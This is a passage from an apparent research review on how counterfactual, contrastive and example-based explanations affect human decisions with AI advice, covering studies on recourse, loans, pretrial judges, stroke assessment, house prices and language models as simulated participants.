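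Human ratings of feasibility predicted satisfaction in the study by Domnich and colleagues, but the computed measures here mostly did not. The two results are compatible because none of the seven measures covers whether a person could make the change, and because the earlier study's feasibility ratings and satisfaction scores came from the same people. Neither satisfaction nor a computed measure shows whether a counterfactual helps people achieve anything. Testing that requires an experiment in which people act on the counterfactual.

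### When people follow the advice too closely

Algorithmic recourse is help for people who want to reverse an algorithm's decision, and most recourse methods produce counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested this approach in three experiments, each with about 100 online participants. Participants acted as careers advisers to students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had up to five stars in each of four skills. The adviser chose up to four courses, each worth one star, so that the student's next application would succeed and the student could send it as soon as possible, because a long delay could mean eviction.

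A counterfactual explanation in the rejection letter gave star ratings that would have led to acceptance. Reason codes, which lenders already use, listed the three most important skills in order but gave no target. The program that generated the explanations did not know when the college offered each course. On some schedules, a student could complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. On others they took three, although a different successful plan took two.

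The second experiment compared reason codes with a feature attribution, which was a bar chart showing how much each skill mattered. The third compared reason codes with two counterfactuals shown side by side. The last two columns of the table count only the plans that led to acceptance.

| Experiment and format | Applications accepted | Semesters, schedule suits the explanation | Semesters, schedule does not suit it |
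|---|---|---|---|
| 1: One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1: Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2: Feature attribution | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2: Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3: Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3: Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

Showing people one counterfactual did not lead to significantly more acceptances than showing them reason codes. On unsuitable schedules, acceptances came much later with the counterfactual. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, and the averages imply that about half of the successful plans made with reason codes took two semesters, compared with about a tenth of those made with the counterfactual. In their comments, most participants described copying the counterfactual's courses, while more of them described weighing the skills against the timetable when they had reason codes.

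Two counterfactuals raised acceptance by about 16 percentage points. They also saved time when only one of them suited the schedule (2.13 semesters against 2.34). When neither suited it, participants again tended to follow one of them, and some said they had no choice. Adding how much each skill mattered did not help either, and on unsuitable schedules it slowed people slightly, perhaps because they insisted on the top skill.

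About three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative to reason codes in every experiment. Those who liked counterfactuals praised their exact targets, but those targets also led people to stop looking for a better plan.

Upadhyay and colleagues designed the unsuitable schedules to conflict with the explanation, so the experiments show that counterfactuals can mislead people in this way but not how often they do. The participants were not the rejected students themselves, who would have known their own timetables and had more reason to search for alternatives. But real applicants have many circumstances that no model includes, such as childcare that prevents them from working longer hours. The results support offering more than one counterfactual and stating plainly that there are other ways to get a different decision.

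### What a loan officer needs from a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues wrote for the loan applicant, who might use a counterfactual to understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. A counterfactual designed for the applicant can leave out the information a loan officer most needs to decide whether to trust the refusal.

A counterfactual that is not actionable for the applicant can still be useful to the officer. The applicant cannot undo a late payment, but the officer learns that the refusal depends on a single entry in the file. That entry might be a bank's mistake or the result of a week in hospital, which the officer can check before deciding. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for the two Black students changed their race to white as well as raising their test scores. If the developer had allowed only actionable changes, race would have stayed fixed,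 and anyone checking the model would have seen only the change in test scores. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual in which race stays the same does not prove that the model ignores race.

The applicant also needs the advice to remain true long enough to act on it. During a 19-month wait, the bank may retrain the model, and 3.6 years in the job may no longer be enough. Later changes to the model don't affect the officer's decision, because the officer decides today.

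A close counterfactual means less effort for the applicant, while for the officer it means that the case is near the boundary between refusal and approval, where an AI is often less reliable. But a score or probability can show how near the boundary a case is just as well. In the loan example, the nearest counterfactual is at a distance of 0.8 and the score is 0.8 points short of approval, so the distance gives the officer no information beyond the score.

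A counterfactual's plausibility matters to both the applicant and the loan officer. The applicant cannot follow a counterfactual that describes an impossible person, and the officer has no experience to help judge whether such a person would repay. If the case is realistic, the officer can consider whether 1.6 more years in the job should separate a good borrower from a bad one.

Applicants and loan officers can both benefit from several counterfactuals, but lenders have a reason to limit the number they give applicants. Upadhyay and colleagues explain that institutions fear applicants will game the system or reconstruct the model. An applicant could work out the relative weights of income, time in the job and late payments from just the three single changes in the loan table. A bank can show its own staff all three. Officers need time to read them, but sparsity helps by keeping each one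 short.

The experiments in this section measured satisfaction, learning, understanding and successful plans, not whether people accepted right AI answers and rejected wrong ones. A format that helps applicants could still make a loan officer trust the AI too much. In the experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, people who saw ranges said they trusted the algorithm's decisions more than people who saw points did, although the same algorithm made the decisions for both groups.

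## Counterfactual and contrastive explanations in AI-assisted decisions

A counterfactual shows what the AI's answer depends on, and the decision-maker may know whether the answer should depend on it. Suppose a bank's AI refuses an applicant but would have approved the same person with 1.6 more years in their job. The loan officer may know that the applicant has done the same work for nine years, and that the file shows only two because another company bought the employer. The refusal depends on how the employment was recorded, so the officer has good reason to overrule it.

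How much a counterfactual helps depends on how much more often it looks unreasonable to the decision-maker when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Suppose an officer rejects the AI's advice whenever the counterfactual seems unreasonable. If that happens with 30% of the AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, the officer accepts 70% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.76. If it happens with 20% of both, d′ is 0.

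The change described in a counterfactual can look reasonable even when the AI's answer is wrong, for instance if the AI has no data on an applicant's guaranteed contract. People can also mistake the change for a fact about the case or for advice, as the careers advisers did when they copied the counterfactual's courses.

### What people read into a counterfactual

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people in the United Kingdom on four explanations of models that predicted a high or low risk of disease. The explanations were a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how two features affected the prediction, a counterfactual, and the model itself, shown as a formula or a decision tree. In one counterfactual, the model would have predicted low risk if the patient's glucose level had been 150 and their body mass index 30.

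For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second, so the correct answer to the second was always "cannot infer". With counterfactuals, 53% judged the first statement correctly, compared with 85% with the map, 68% with the bar chart and 50% with the model itself.

The second statement about counterfactuals concerned the importance of the two features that changed. Only 39% of participants recognised that a counterfactual does not reveal this, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In the loan example, an officer who makes this mistake may conclude that the late payment hardly mattered and not check it, although removing it would also have reversed the refusal.

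People made this kind of mistake even more often with the other three formats. For instance, many wrongly inferred from the bar chart whether a feature had raised or lowered a particular patient's risk. Counterfactuals were the least misleading of the four formats by this measure, but participants judged different statements for each format, and some may have been harder to judge. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than the chart or the map, and the least detailed of the four.

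### Judges and a pretrial risk tool

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) showed counterfactuals to eight sitting judges in two US states. The judges' districts use the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest if released before trial. The tool uses nine facts, including the defendant's age and past missed court dates. Courts convert its scores into a recommendation, such as release with a monthly phone call or with electronic monitoring.

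The judges thought aloud about invented but realistic cases. They first saw the tool's recommendation and made a decision. They then saw a list of changes, each to one of the nine facts, that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and they could revise their decision.

All eight judges at first took the changes as new facts about the defendant. One wanted to know what the additional pending charge was for. Others could not see how the same defendant could have both a stricter and a more lenient recommendation. Once the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored the changes and said they had to decide about the actual defendant.

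The first four judges had received a short tutorial and answered questions that tested their understanding of it. The researchers gave the other four a live presentation, with examples of how a counterfactual could inform a decision. Nearly all of these judges could then explain what a counterfactual was, but the presentation did not change how they responded to the cases.

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Judges often reason counterfactually, for instance when they ask whether a victim would still have been hurt if the defendant had taken more care. But that question is about the defendant's conduct in the case. The tool's counterfactuals varied the defendant's criminal history, which the defendant could no longer change and which the judges did not usually imagine being different.

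This could explain why the judges dismissed the counterfactuals, but it explains the initial misreading less well, since nearly half of the lay participants tested by Xuan and colleagues also misjudged what a counterfactual told them. The judges may also have ignored explanations of the tool because, as several said, they gave its scores little weight and looked mainly at the charge and the defendant's record. The study with judges tried only one display, with two boxes of possible changes, and other designs might have caused less confusion.

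One judge did see a use for counterfactuals. If a single change moved the recommendation from a monthly phone call to home detention, this judge would question why the tool was so sensitive. The judge might also discount an old missed court date if the defendant had since gone through treatment. Counterfactuals are supposed to help in these ways, but the judge described them partly in answer to the researchers' questions and did neither in any of the cases. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that judges might find it more natural to ask the tool about a particular change than to read a list of changes.

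Misreading a counterfactual could do serious harm. A judge who detained someone because of a conviction that existed only in the counterfactual would probably violate the defendant's right to due process.

### Therapists assessing stroke patients

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) measured how often people accepted right and wrong AI outputs with and without counterfactuals. Seven therapists and ten students without relevant experience watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth, as if drinking. The participants assessed how far each patient could move and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning the trunk.

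Participants assessed each video on their own, then saw the AI's output and could change their answer. In one condition, a feature attribution showed the three measurements that mattered most, on a chart that compared the patient's affected and unaffected sides. In the other, participants saw the same chart and text describing which changes would alter the AI's score. For instance, the score would fall from full to limited movement if two joint measurements fell to 0.65 and 0.19. Each condition had eight cases, and the AI was wrong in five of them.

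The table shows how acceptance changed when counterfactuals accompanied the chart. The percentages and the last row are calculated from the published counts.

| | Therapists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 fewer of 35 (−31 points) | 28 fewer of 50 (−56 points) |
| Right outputs accepted | 6 fewer of 21 (−29 points) | 4 fewer of 30 (−13 points) |
| AI accuracy at which the two conditions would give equally many right decisions | 52% | 81% |

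Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%, but that is the net gain in right decisions (29 out of 136). With counterfactuals, therapists rejected both right and wrong AI outputs more often, by almost the same amount, which looks like general scepticism. If the AI were right more than about half the time, therapists would make fewer right decisions with counterfactuals than without them. The students, however, seem to have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

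Even the students' improvement is doubtful. When the AI was wrong, their performance fell by 18 points on a 100-point scale after they saw its output with only the chart, and by 14 points when they also saw counterfactuals. This four-point difference is far smaller than the 56-point difference in acceptance. Their answers before they saw any AI output probably already differed between the two conditions, perhaps because some videos were harder than others.

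Participants rated their trust at 74 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower rating more accurate because the AI was right in only 37.5% of the cases. But they had chosen the cases to include many AI errors. In ordinary testing, the AI scored 0.93 for range of movement and 0.79 for compensation, where 1 is perfect, so the same distrust would be misplaced in a clinic. Counterfactuals also added 18 seconds to each decision, and participants found the version with counterfactuals more frustrating and less useful.

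### Single values and ranges for house prices

A counterfactual can also make people more willing to use an AI. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 online participants to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanation, another saw how much each feature contributed to the price, and a third saw a point counterfactual, which gave one set of changes that would lower the AI's estimate by €50,000. The fourth saw an interval counterfactual, which gave a range of values for each feature.

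The experiment had three parts:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the features, the AI's estimate and any explanation, then estimated the true price.
2. For 20 more, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the AI's answer.
3. For the last 30, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price. Better estimates gave them a better chance of winning a gift card.

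In the first part, the interval group's estimates were significantly closer to the true prices than those of the control group, which got no explanations. The other two groups also did somewhat better than the control group, but not significantly. In the second part, the groups did not differ significantly, even in predicting the AI's answer.

In the third part, only the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the control group. This effect disappeared for houses with three of their ten features hidden. Every group chose the AI in more than half of those cases, perhaps because people had less information for their own estimates.

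The data do not establish that the intervals were better than single values, although Röber and colleagues describe the intervals as clearly superior. In the first part, the estimated improvement over the control group was 0.164 for intervals (p < 0.05) and 0.123 for single values (p = 0.079), on a standardised scale. The researchers found no significant differences between the three explanation formats.

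Greater reliance probably improved estimates on average, because people in all groups tended to make larger errors when they estimated the price themselves than when they chose the AI. But participants made this choice after seeing only the house's features, not the AI's estimate for that house. They could not notice when an estimate looked wrong, so the choice measured their general readiness to use the AI. With a less accurate AI, the same readiness could have made their estimates worse. The researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the additional trust was justified.

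The better estimates in the first part are also hard to interpret, because intervals may have helped people correct the AI's errors or may have led them to stay closer to an AI that was usually more accurate than they were.

### Explaining the AI's confidence

Many AI systems report how confident they are, and a counterfactual can explain that score too. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, search for a small change that moves the confidence past a chosen threshold without changing the AI's answer. If x is the present case, x′ the changed one, U the confidence and T the threshold, the program minimises

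d(x, x′) + |U(x′) − T|

Two conditions apply: U(x′) must be on the other side of T, and the predicted class must stay the same.

In one example, the AI predicts that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000, with a confidence of 57.8%. A user who asks why the confidence is not below 45% learns that it would be 30.1% if the person were a manager and 42.1% if they had a skilled specialist job. The prediction itself would not change in either case. If the user knows that the worker has just become a manager, the AI's original confidence is clearly too high.

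Le and colleagues tested two displays, a table of changed cases and a graph of how the AI's confidence varies with one feature. Participants used them in predicting people's income and whether employees would leave their company. With either display, people understood the AI better and trusted it more than people without explanations. To test understanding, the study asked participants to pick which of several people the AI would be most confident about. This measured how well they could predict the AI, but not how well they could spot its mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), leaves the effect on decisions to future work.

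### Comparing the AI's answer with the likely human one

A contrastive explanation compares two answers instead of changing the case. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* reports an experiment in which 628 online participants chose which of seven exercises was best for fictional people. One such person, Natalie, was a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which builds more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

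The researchers predicted the human answer with a model trained on choices that other laypeople had made without help. A second model, trained on an expert's choices, identified where the two exercises differed, and a language model described these differences in text. An ordinary explanation gave only the reasons for the AI's choice.

Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned form of help, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right in about 71% of cases.

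| Help | Correct with this help | Followed wrong advice | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 30% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted answer did better afterwards than people who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The gain was less than half a question out of five, measured immediately after the task. Another group saw a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise and scored 41% afterwards. The difference between this group and the predicted-answer group was not quite significant (p = 0.09), so the evidence that the prediction itself matters is weaker.

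Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance, but the experiment's design made a reduction unlikely. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose, and the explanation compared this with another wrong exercise, not with the right one. Some participants would have chosen the AI's wrong exercise even without advice, so the 58% overstates how often the AI misled them.

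A counter-explanation argues against the AI's own answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved final accuracy by 8–20% when the system showed them only when people's trust in it was high. Overreliance and underreliance combined fell by 19–36%, so a rise in underreliance did not cancel out the gain. Showing counter-explanations every time helped less, and in one task it made people with high trust less accurate than showing none. The paper suggests that people examine counter-explanations less closely when they always appear.

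## Comparisons with feature attributions on tabular and text decisions

Results from images may not carry over to the tables and text that loan officers and judges mostly work from. People judging familiar photographs did better with neighbours than with heatmaps, while physicians reading chest radiographs did better with boxes than with prototypes. For a loan application, a feature attribution fits into a short bar chart, but each neighbour adds a row of values, and the decision-maker has to work out which differences matter.

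### Five experiments side by side

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, ran the largest comparison. Participants predicted either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether spruce and fir were the main trees in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the reoffending task. In each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's and then predicted again. One group saw no explanation. Each of the others saw either the overall importance of each feature, a feature attribution for that case, neighbours, or counterfactuals.

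*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa and colleagues, 2021) tested contrastive examples as well as contrastive rules in the insulin-dose study mentioned earlier. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen and colleagues), 26 people thought aloud while judging either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions a biography described. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) used loan applications. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) used photographs of birds, but is included here because removing the labels from the neighbours turned out to matter.

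The percentages for Chen and colleagues combine their two tasks and come from the published counts.

| Experiment | Task and sample | What people saw | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yin | Reoffending (782 people), forest cover (561) | Attributions, counterfactuals, or two neighbours the AI had classified correctly | Reoffending: attributions helped people accept it, neighbours did not | Reoffending: attributions helped people reject it, neighbours did not |
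| Van der Waa and colleagues | Insulin doses, laypeople | Contrastive rules or examples | Both formats persuaded people to follow it | Both formats persuaded people to follow it |
| Chen and colleagues | Income or profession (26 people) | Attributions, or two neighbours with the AI's answer and the true label | Correct decisions: 88% with attributions, 88% with neighbours, 70% alone | Correct decisions: 21% with attributions, 44% with neighbours, 44% alone |
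| Casolin and colleagues | Bird species (274 people) | Attributions, two neighbours without labels, both, or neither | Gave up a wrong first answer for it: 33% with attributions, 49% with neighbours, 50% with both, 41% with neither | Kept a right first answer: 84% with attributions, 79% with neighbours, 73% with both, 89% with neither |
| Cau and Spano | Loans (288 people) | Attributions, rules, three counterfactuals, or three neighbours with the AI's answers | Counterfactuals raised acceptance | No effect among the main findings |

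The entries for Wang and Yin follow the summary by Casolin and colleagues. Chen and colleagues agree that neighbours did worse than attributions in Wang and Yin's experiment, but they also list it among the studies in which attributions increased overreliance. On the forest task, many of the explanations met none of the experiment's three goals: improving people's understanding of the model, making them aware of its uncertainty and calibrating their trust. On the reoffending task, attributions met more of these goals than the other formats, and counterfactuals did not seem to improve trust calibration. Wang and Yin's later paper, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports three experiments and reaches the same conclusion about attributions, even for a complex model.

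Casolin and colleagues found that final accuracy was about the same in every group (63% to 67%). Neighbours mainly changed people's readiness to accept advice. Applying the formulas for d′ and c to the average rates gives a d′ of about 1.0 with no explanation, 0.8 with neighbours, 0.6 with both formats and 0.5 with attributions, while c falls from 0.7 with no explanation to 0.4 with neighbours. These figures are rough, partly because the researchers entered 50% for anyone who had no relevant cases. Most clearly, people who saw examples, with or without attributions, gave up more right first answers than people who saw no explanation (95% confidence interval for the difference: 1 to 25 percentage points).

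Participants in Cau and Spano's experiment decided on eight loan applications, and the AI was right about five of them. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, feature attributions did not produce the most accurate decisions. Counterfactuals were harder to understand than other explanations, but they improved accuracy overall, apparently because people agreed with the AI more often when it was right. This is weak evidence that counterfactuals helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the same result could occur if people were more willing to accept any advice.

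People in the same experiment followed the AI much more when its confidence score was high. The researchers had deliberately balanced the eight cases so that the AI was right in only two of the four high-confidence answers and in three of the four low-confidence ones. Anyone who used confidence as a guide, which would normally be sensible, therefore did worse.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Silva and colleagues tested 286 people on a wide range of formats, including attributions, similar cases, counterfactuals and confidence scores. They emphasise the benefits of counterfactuals and the shortcomings of confidence scores. Du and colleagues (2022) compared attributions with examples among healthcare practitioners. According to Casolin and colleagues, the two formats did not differ significantly in how often the practitioners accepted recommendations. One format could still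 have led them to accept more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones.

### Why neighbours helped in the think-aloud study

Chen and colleagues had each participant judge 16 cases alone, then again with the AI's advice. For half the cases, participants saw an attribution made with LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near the case being judged. For the other half, they saw the two nearest training cases, each with the AI's answer and the true label.

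The two formats led to equally many correct decisions when the AI was right and differed only when it was wrong. Chen and colleagues describe three ways participants came to overrule the AI: they had a strong opinion of their own about the case, they found something wrong in the explanation, or they noticed a sign that the AI was unreliable. When the AI had misjudged both neighbours, participants had a very clear sign that it was unreliable.

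The published counts can be used to test how much this sign mattered. The table covers only cases where the AI's advice was wrong and shows how many final decisions were right.

| | Attributions | Neighbours, AI right about at least one | Neighbours, AI wrong about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 13 of 31 (42%) | 11 of 23 (48%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| First answer wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 3 of 32 (9%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |

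Without the double error, people did hardly any better with neighbours than with attributions. When it was present, they nearly always reached the right answer, even if they had been wrong at first. The second row is important because relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave out cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong. The income task had only two answers, so anyone who was wrong at first had agreed with the wrong AI, and the neighbours persuaded some of these people to correct the shared error.

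Errors by the AI on both neighbours were also an accurate warning that its advice was wrong. They appeared in 23 of the 78 decisions with wrong advice and in none of the 130 with right advice. An error on only one neighbour was uninformative, since it appeared in 28% of decisions whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants mostly seem to have ignored it. When the advice was wrong and the AI had misjudged one neighbour, they made the right decision in only 5 of 22 cases.

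The numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues chose the categories after hearing what participants said. The double errors may also have coincided with blatant mistakes by the AI. People had been right on their own in 15 of the 23 cases with a double error, compared with 23 of the other 55. Separating the cases by first answer, as the table does, removes only part of this problem.

The participants' comments suggest that attributions also did some harm. One person complained that highlighted words made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading the biography. In the income task, people who saw attributions switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one eight times. In five of these cases, they said they had no strong opinion and deferred to the AI. In the biography task, people sometimes followed the AI even though they thought the highlighted words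 were meaningless. Even so, 11 participants preferred attributions and 10 preferred neighbours. Seven of the 11 who preferred attributions had made better decisions with neighbours.

Chen and colleagues report complementary performance, because people with neighbours were right in 71% of cases on both tasks, compared with 62.5% for the AI. That result depends on the mix of cases, because the researchers had added AI errors. On ordinary data, the income model was right in 81% of cases and the biography model in 75%. At those accuracy rates, the same people would barely improve on the AI with neighbours, being right in about 81% and 76% of cases. With attributions, they would be right in about 73% of cases on both tasks.

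In the income task, the simple rule of following the AI except when it had misjudged both neighbours would also have done slightly better than the participants, with 75% correct decisions. Neighbours with true labels contained useful information about the AI's reliability, but a program could have used that information to lower the AI's stated confidence, without anyone having to compare rows of census data.

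### Does this detail explain the conflict with Wang and Yin?

Wang and Yin's system chose only examples that the AI had classified correctly, one with the same answer as the present case and one with a different answer, so the examples could not show people that the AI had been wrong on similar cases. Chen and colleagues think this is probably why their own results differ. They add that choosing examples this way may also have made them less similar to the present case, and so harder to reason from.

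Other results fit this explanation. The neighbours in the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues had no labels and did not improve decisions. Cau and Spano modelled their neighbours on those of Chen and colleagues but showed only the AI's answers for them, and they report no benefit from neighbours among their main findings. A loan officer who sees that an AI would refuse three similar applicants learns that it is consistent, but cannot tell whether those refusals are correct. Cau and Spano also describe an earlier stock-trading experiment in which examples led people to follow a confident but wrong AI more often than attributions or rules did.

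The missing warning can explain why neighbours failed in Wang and Yin's experiment, but not why attributions succeeded there and failed in the think-aloud study. Different baselines may explain part of this conflict. Wang and Yin compared attributions with AI advice that had no explanation. Chen and colleagues compared them with people who had no AI, so the fall in accuracy on wrong advice, from 44% to 21%, reflects the effects of both the advice and the attributions. Attributions could reduce the harm from wrong advice and still leave people worse off than if they had received no such advice.

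Task knowledge is an alternative explanation. To see that an attribution gives too much weight to a feature, people need some idea of how much that feature should matter. Attributions helped on the reoffending task, which participants thought they understood, but not on the forest cover task. However, in the think-aloud study, attributions did little to help people when the AI was wrong about salaries and professions, which most people also know something about. Task knowledge may be necessary for attributions to help, but it may not be enough.

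The type of data is a less likely cause. Both of Wang and Yin's tasks used tables, and Chen and colleagues found an advantage for neighbours with a table as well as with text. Differences between the participants are a more plausible cause. Wang and Yin tested 1,343 people. The think-aloud study tested 26, of whom nearly three-quarters had graduate degrees and 42% called themselves experts in machine learning. People with that background may be quicker to look for an AI's mistakes. Thinking aloud may also have favoured neighbours, because they take more study than a bar chart.

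The true labels probably account for much of the difference in how neighbours performed, but none of these experiments tested this directly. A direct test would show everyone the same neighbours and randomly vary whether the AI's answers and the true labels appeared beside them.

### Examples also teach the task

A labelled neighbour gives people evidence about the task, whereas a feature attribution describes only the model. People who see neighbours therefore get more training in the task, and an experiment may find that neighbours are better for that reason alone.

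Some think-aloud participants learned from the examples. One did not recognise an organisation in a biography, saw it again in a neighbour's biography, concluded that it had to do with teaching, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher. The labels alone were also informative. Copying the nearest neighbour's true label would have been correct 63% of the time on income and 60% on biographies, about as often as participants were on their own.

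But teaching does not seem to explain most of the advantage in that study. If people had learned to judge incomes and biographies better, they should also have corrected more of their own mistakes when the AI was right. They corrected 62% of these mistakes with neighbours and 71% with attributions. They also gained very little on wrong advice when there was no double error. Everyone had first practised on five cases with feedback, which may have left less to learn from the neighbours.

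In other experiments, it is harder to tell what the explanations contributed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses a study in which people tried to spot deceptive text. They saw two neighbours, a LIME heatmap over the words, or a heatmap that highlighted words at random. The neighbours and LIME heatmaps contained information that could improve decisions, but all three displays improved accuracy. The random heatmap contained no information about which texts were deceptive, so its gain must have had another cause, such as closer reading. If a study compared neighbours only with no explanation, researchers could easily credit the whole improvement to the neighbours.

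Designers can also use the teaching effect by showing people examples before they start to work with an AI. *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (Lee et al., 2024) tested this with a system that assesses stroke patients' exercises. During onboarding, health professionals explored the training cases nearest to a given case. They later made more right decisions and fewer wrong ones than with only feature attributions, shown during the decisions. This use of neighbours is promising because it adds no time to later decisions. However, the comparison changed the timing and amount of help as well as the format, so some of the gain could have come from extra practice rather than from learning about the AI.

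What a hospital or bank should buy depends on whether examples help by teaching the task or by exposing the AI's errors. If the benefit comes from teaching, a good set of past cases might help just as much without an AI, and the effect should fade as staff gain experience. If it comes from exposing errors, the examples need to include the AI's answers and the true outcomes, and experienced staff may keep benefiting. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. That would also show how much of the benefit teaching could explain.

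### Predicting the AI's answer

An explanation can teach people about the model instead of the task. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured what people learned about a model by how well they could predict its answers on movie reviews and on census data about income. They compared LIME, rules, a method based on the model's decision boundary, prototypes, and a combination of all four.

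Participants took two tests. In the first, they studied cases with explanations and then predicted the model's answers on new cases without explanations, so that an explanation couldn't give away the answer. In the second, they saw a case and the model's answer, and predicted what the model would do if the case changed in a particular way.

Clear evidence of a benefit was rare. LIME helped people predict the model on the census data, and prototypes helped in the test with changed cases. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them. The results do not show that either attributions or examples are generally better, even at describing the model.

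The second part of the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues shows how much predicting an AI's answer can differ from judging its advice. Participants saw four new photographs and guessed the AI's answer from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the species it had chosen, people guessed its answer 34 percentage points more often with examples than with attributions. When the AI was right but only one neighbour matched its answer, they guessed it 29 points less often with examples.

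People could probably work out the AI's answer by matching the pictures to the reference photographs of each species. This did not explain why the AI gave that answer, and it did not protect them from wrong advice in the first part of the experiment. The researchers doubt that their test measured understanding.

### Language models in place of participants

Experiments that vary one detail at a time require many participants. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley tested whether multimodal language models, which accept both text and images, could stand in for human participants. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier user studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They asked only whether the models would rank the explanation formats in the same order as people had, and did not expect them to match people's scores.

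Comparing ranks is useful because a model can put conditions in the right order even when its accuracy differs from people's. Suppose its accuracy exceeds people's by 15 points with neighbours and by 12 points without an AI. These errors differ by only 3 points, so the model will still rank the two conditions correctly if people's scores are more than 3 points apart. In the income task, people were right in 71.1% of cases with neighbours, 61.1% alone and 60.6% with attributions. A model's errors could differ by almost 10 points without reversing the order of the first two conditions, but a difference of more than half a point could reverse the order of the last two.

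For the rerun, each language model judged 416 cases from an older census dataset three times: without AI advice, with the AI's answer and a LIME attribution, and with the AI's answer and two neighbours, labelled as in the original. The rank correlation with the human results was positive for all 14 models and averaged 0.67. The 95% interval was entirely above zero for eight models.

This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because with only three conditions, half of all possible orders give a positive correlation. Four models reproduced the full human order, one had a tie, and nine had two adjacent conditions the wrong way round, which gives a correlation of 0.5. A model could get 0.5 whether or not it reproduced the main finding. Models that swapped attributions and working alone still reproduced it, and the human difference between those two was negligible, but models that swapped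 neighbours and working alone missed it.

The biography task could not be tested usefully with language models, because they classified the biographies so well without explanations that explanations could help little. Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main analysis. The same problem will affect any task that is much easier for language models than for people.

The rerun also measured only overall accuracy. It did not test whether the models followed wrong advice more often with attributions than with neighbours, as the human participants did, or whether a double error made them overrule the AI. The prompts told each model to reason step by step, much like a person asked to think aloud, so it could not skip the explanation as a busy decision-maker can. Repeated answers from one model also may not vary in the way that answers from people with different knowledge and habits do.

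The models did better on some of the other studies. In a version of the drink-driving experiment with invented data, eight of the 14 models put counterfactual, causal and no explanations in the same order as the human results. Across four of the studies, models were more likely to reproduce larger human differences (correlation of 0.54 over 26 comparisons). Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

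The unresolved question about true labels would suit this use. Researchers could remove the true labels, the AI's answers or both from the neighbouring examples and see whether the models' advantage disappears. If it did, a human experiment could focus on that comparison, with enough participants to measure separately how often people accept right and wrong advice.

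## Whether these explanations help people find unfair or wrongly trained models

A loan officer judges one recommendation at a time, but someone checking the model has to judge how it treats all applicants. A model that takes a point off every woman's score may still be right to recommend refusing a loan to a woman who would not have repaid it. People who are good at spotting wrong answers may therefore miss an unfair model.

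A model can also learn to rely on spurious cues or proxies in its training data. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in training for the wrong reason. For example, if most X-rays of arthritic knees came from one hospital, a network may learn to recognise that hospital's tag on the image instead of the arthritis. A proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected attribute such as gender or race. A model that isn't given gender as an input can still treat women worse if it penalises applicants from women's colleges.

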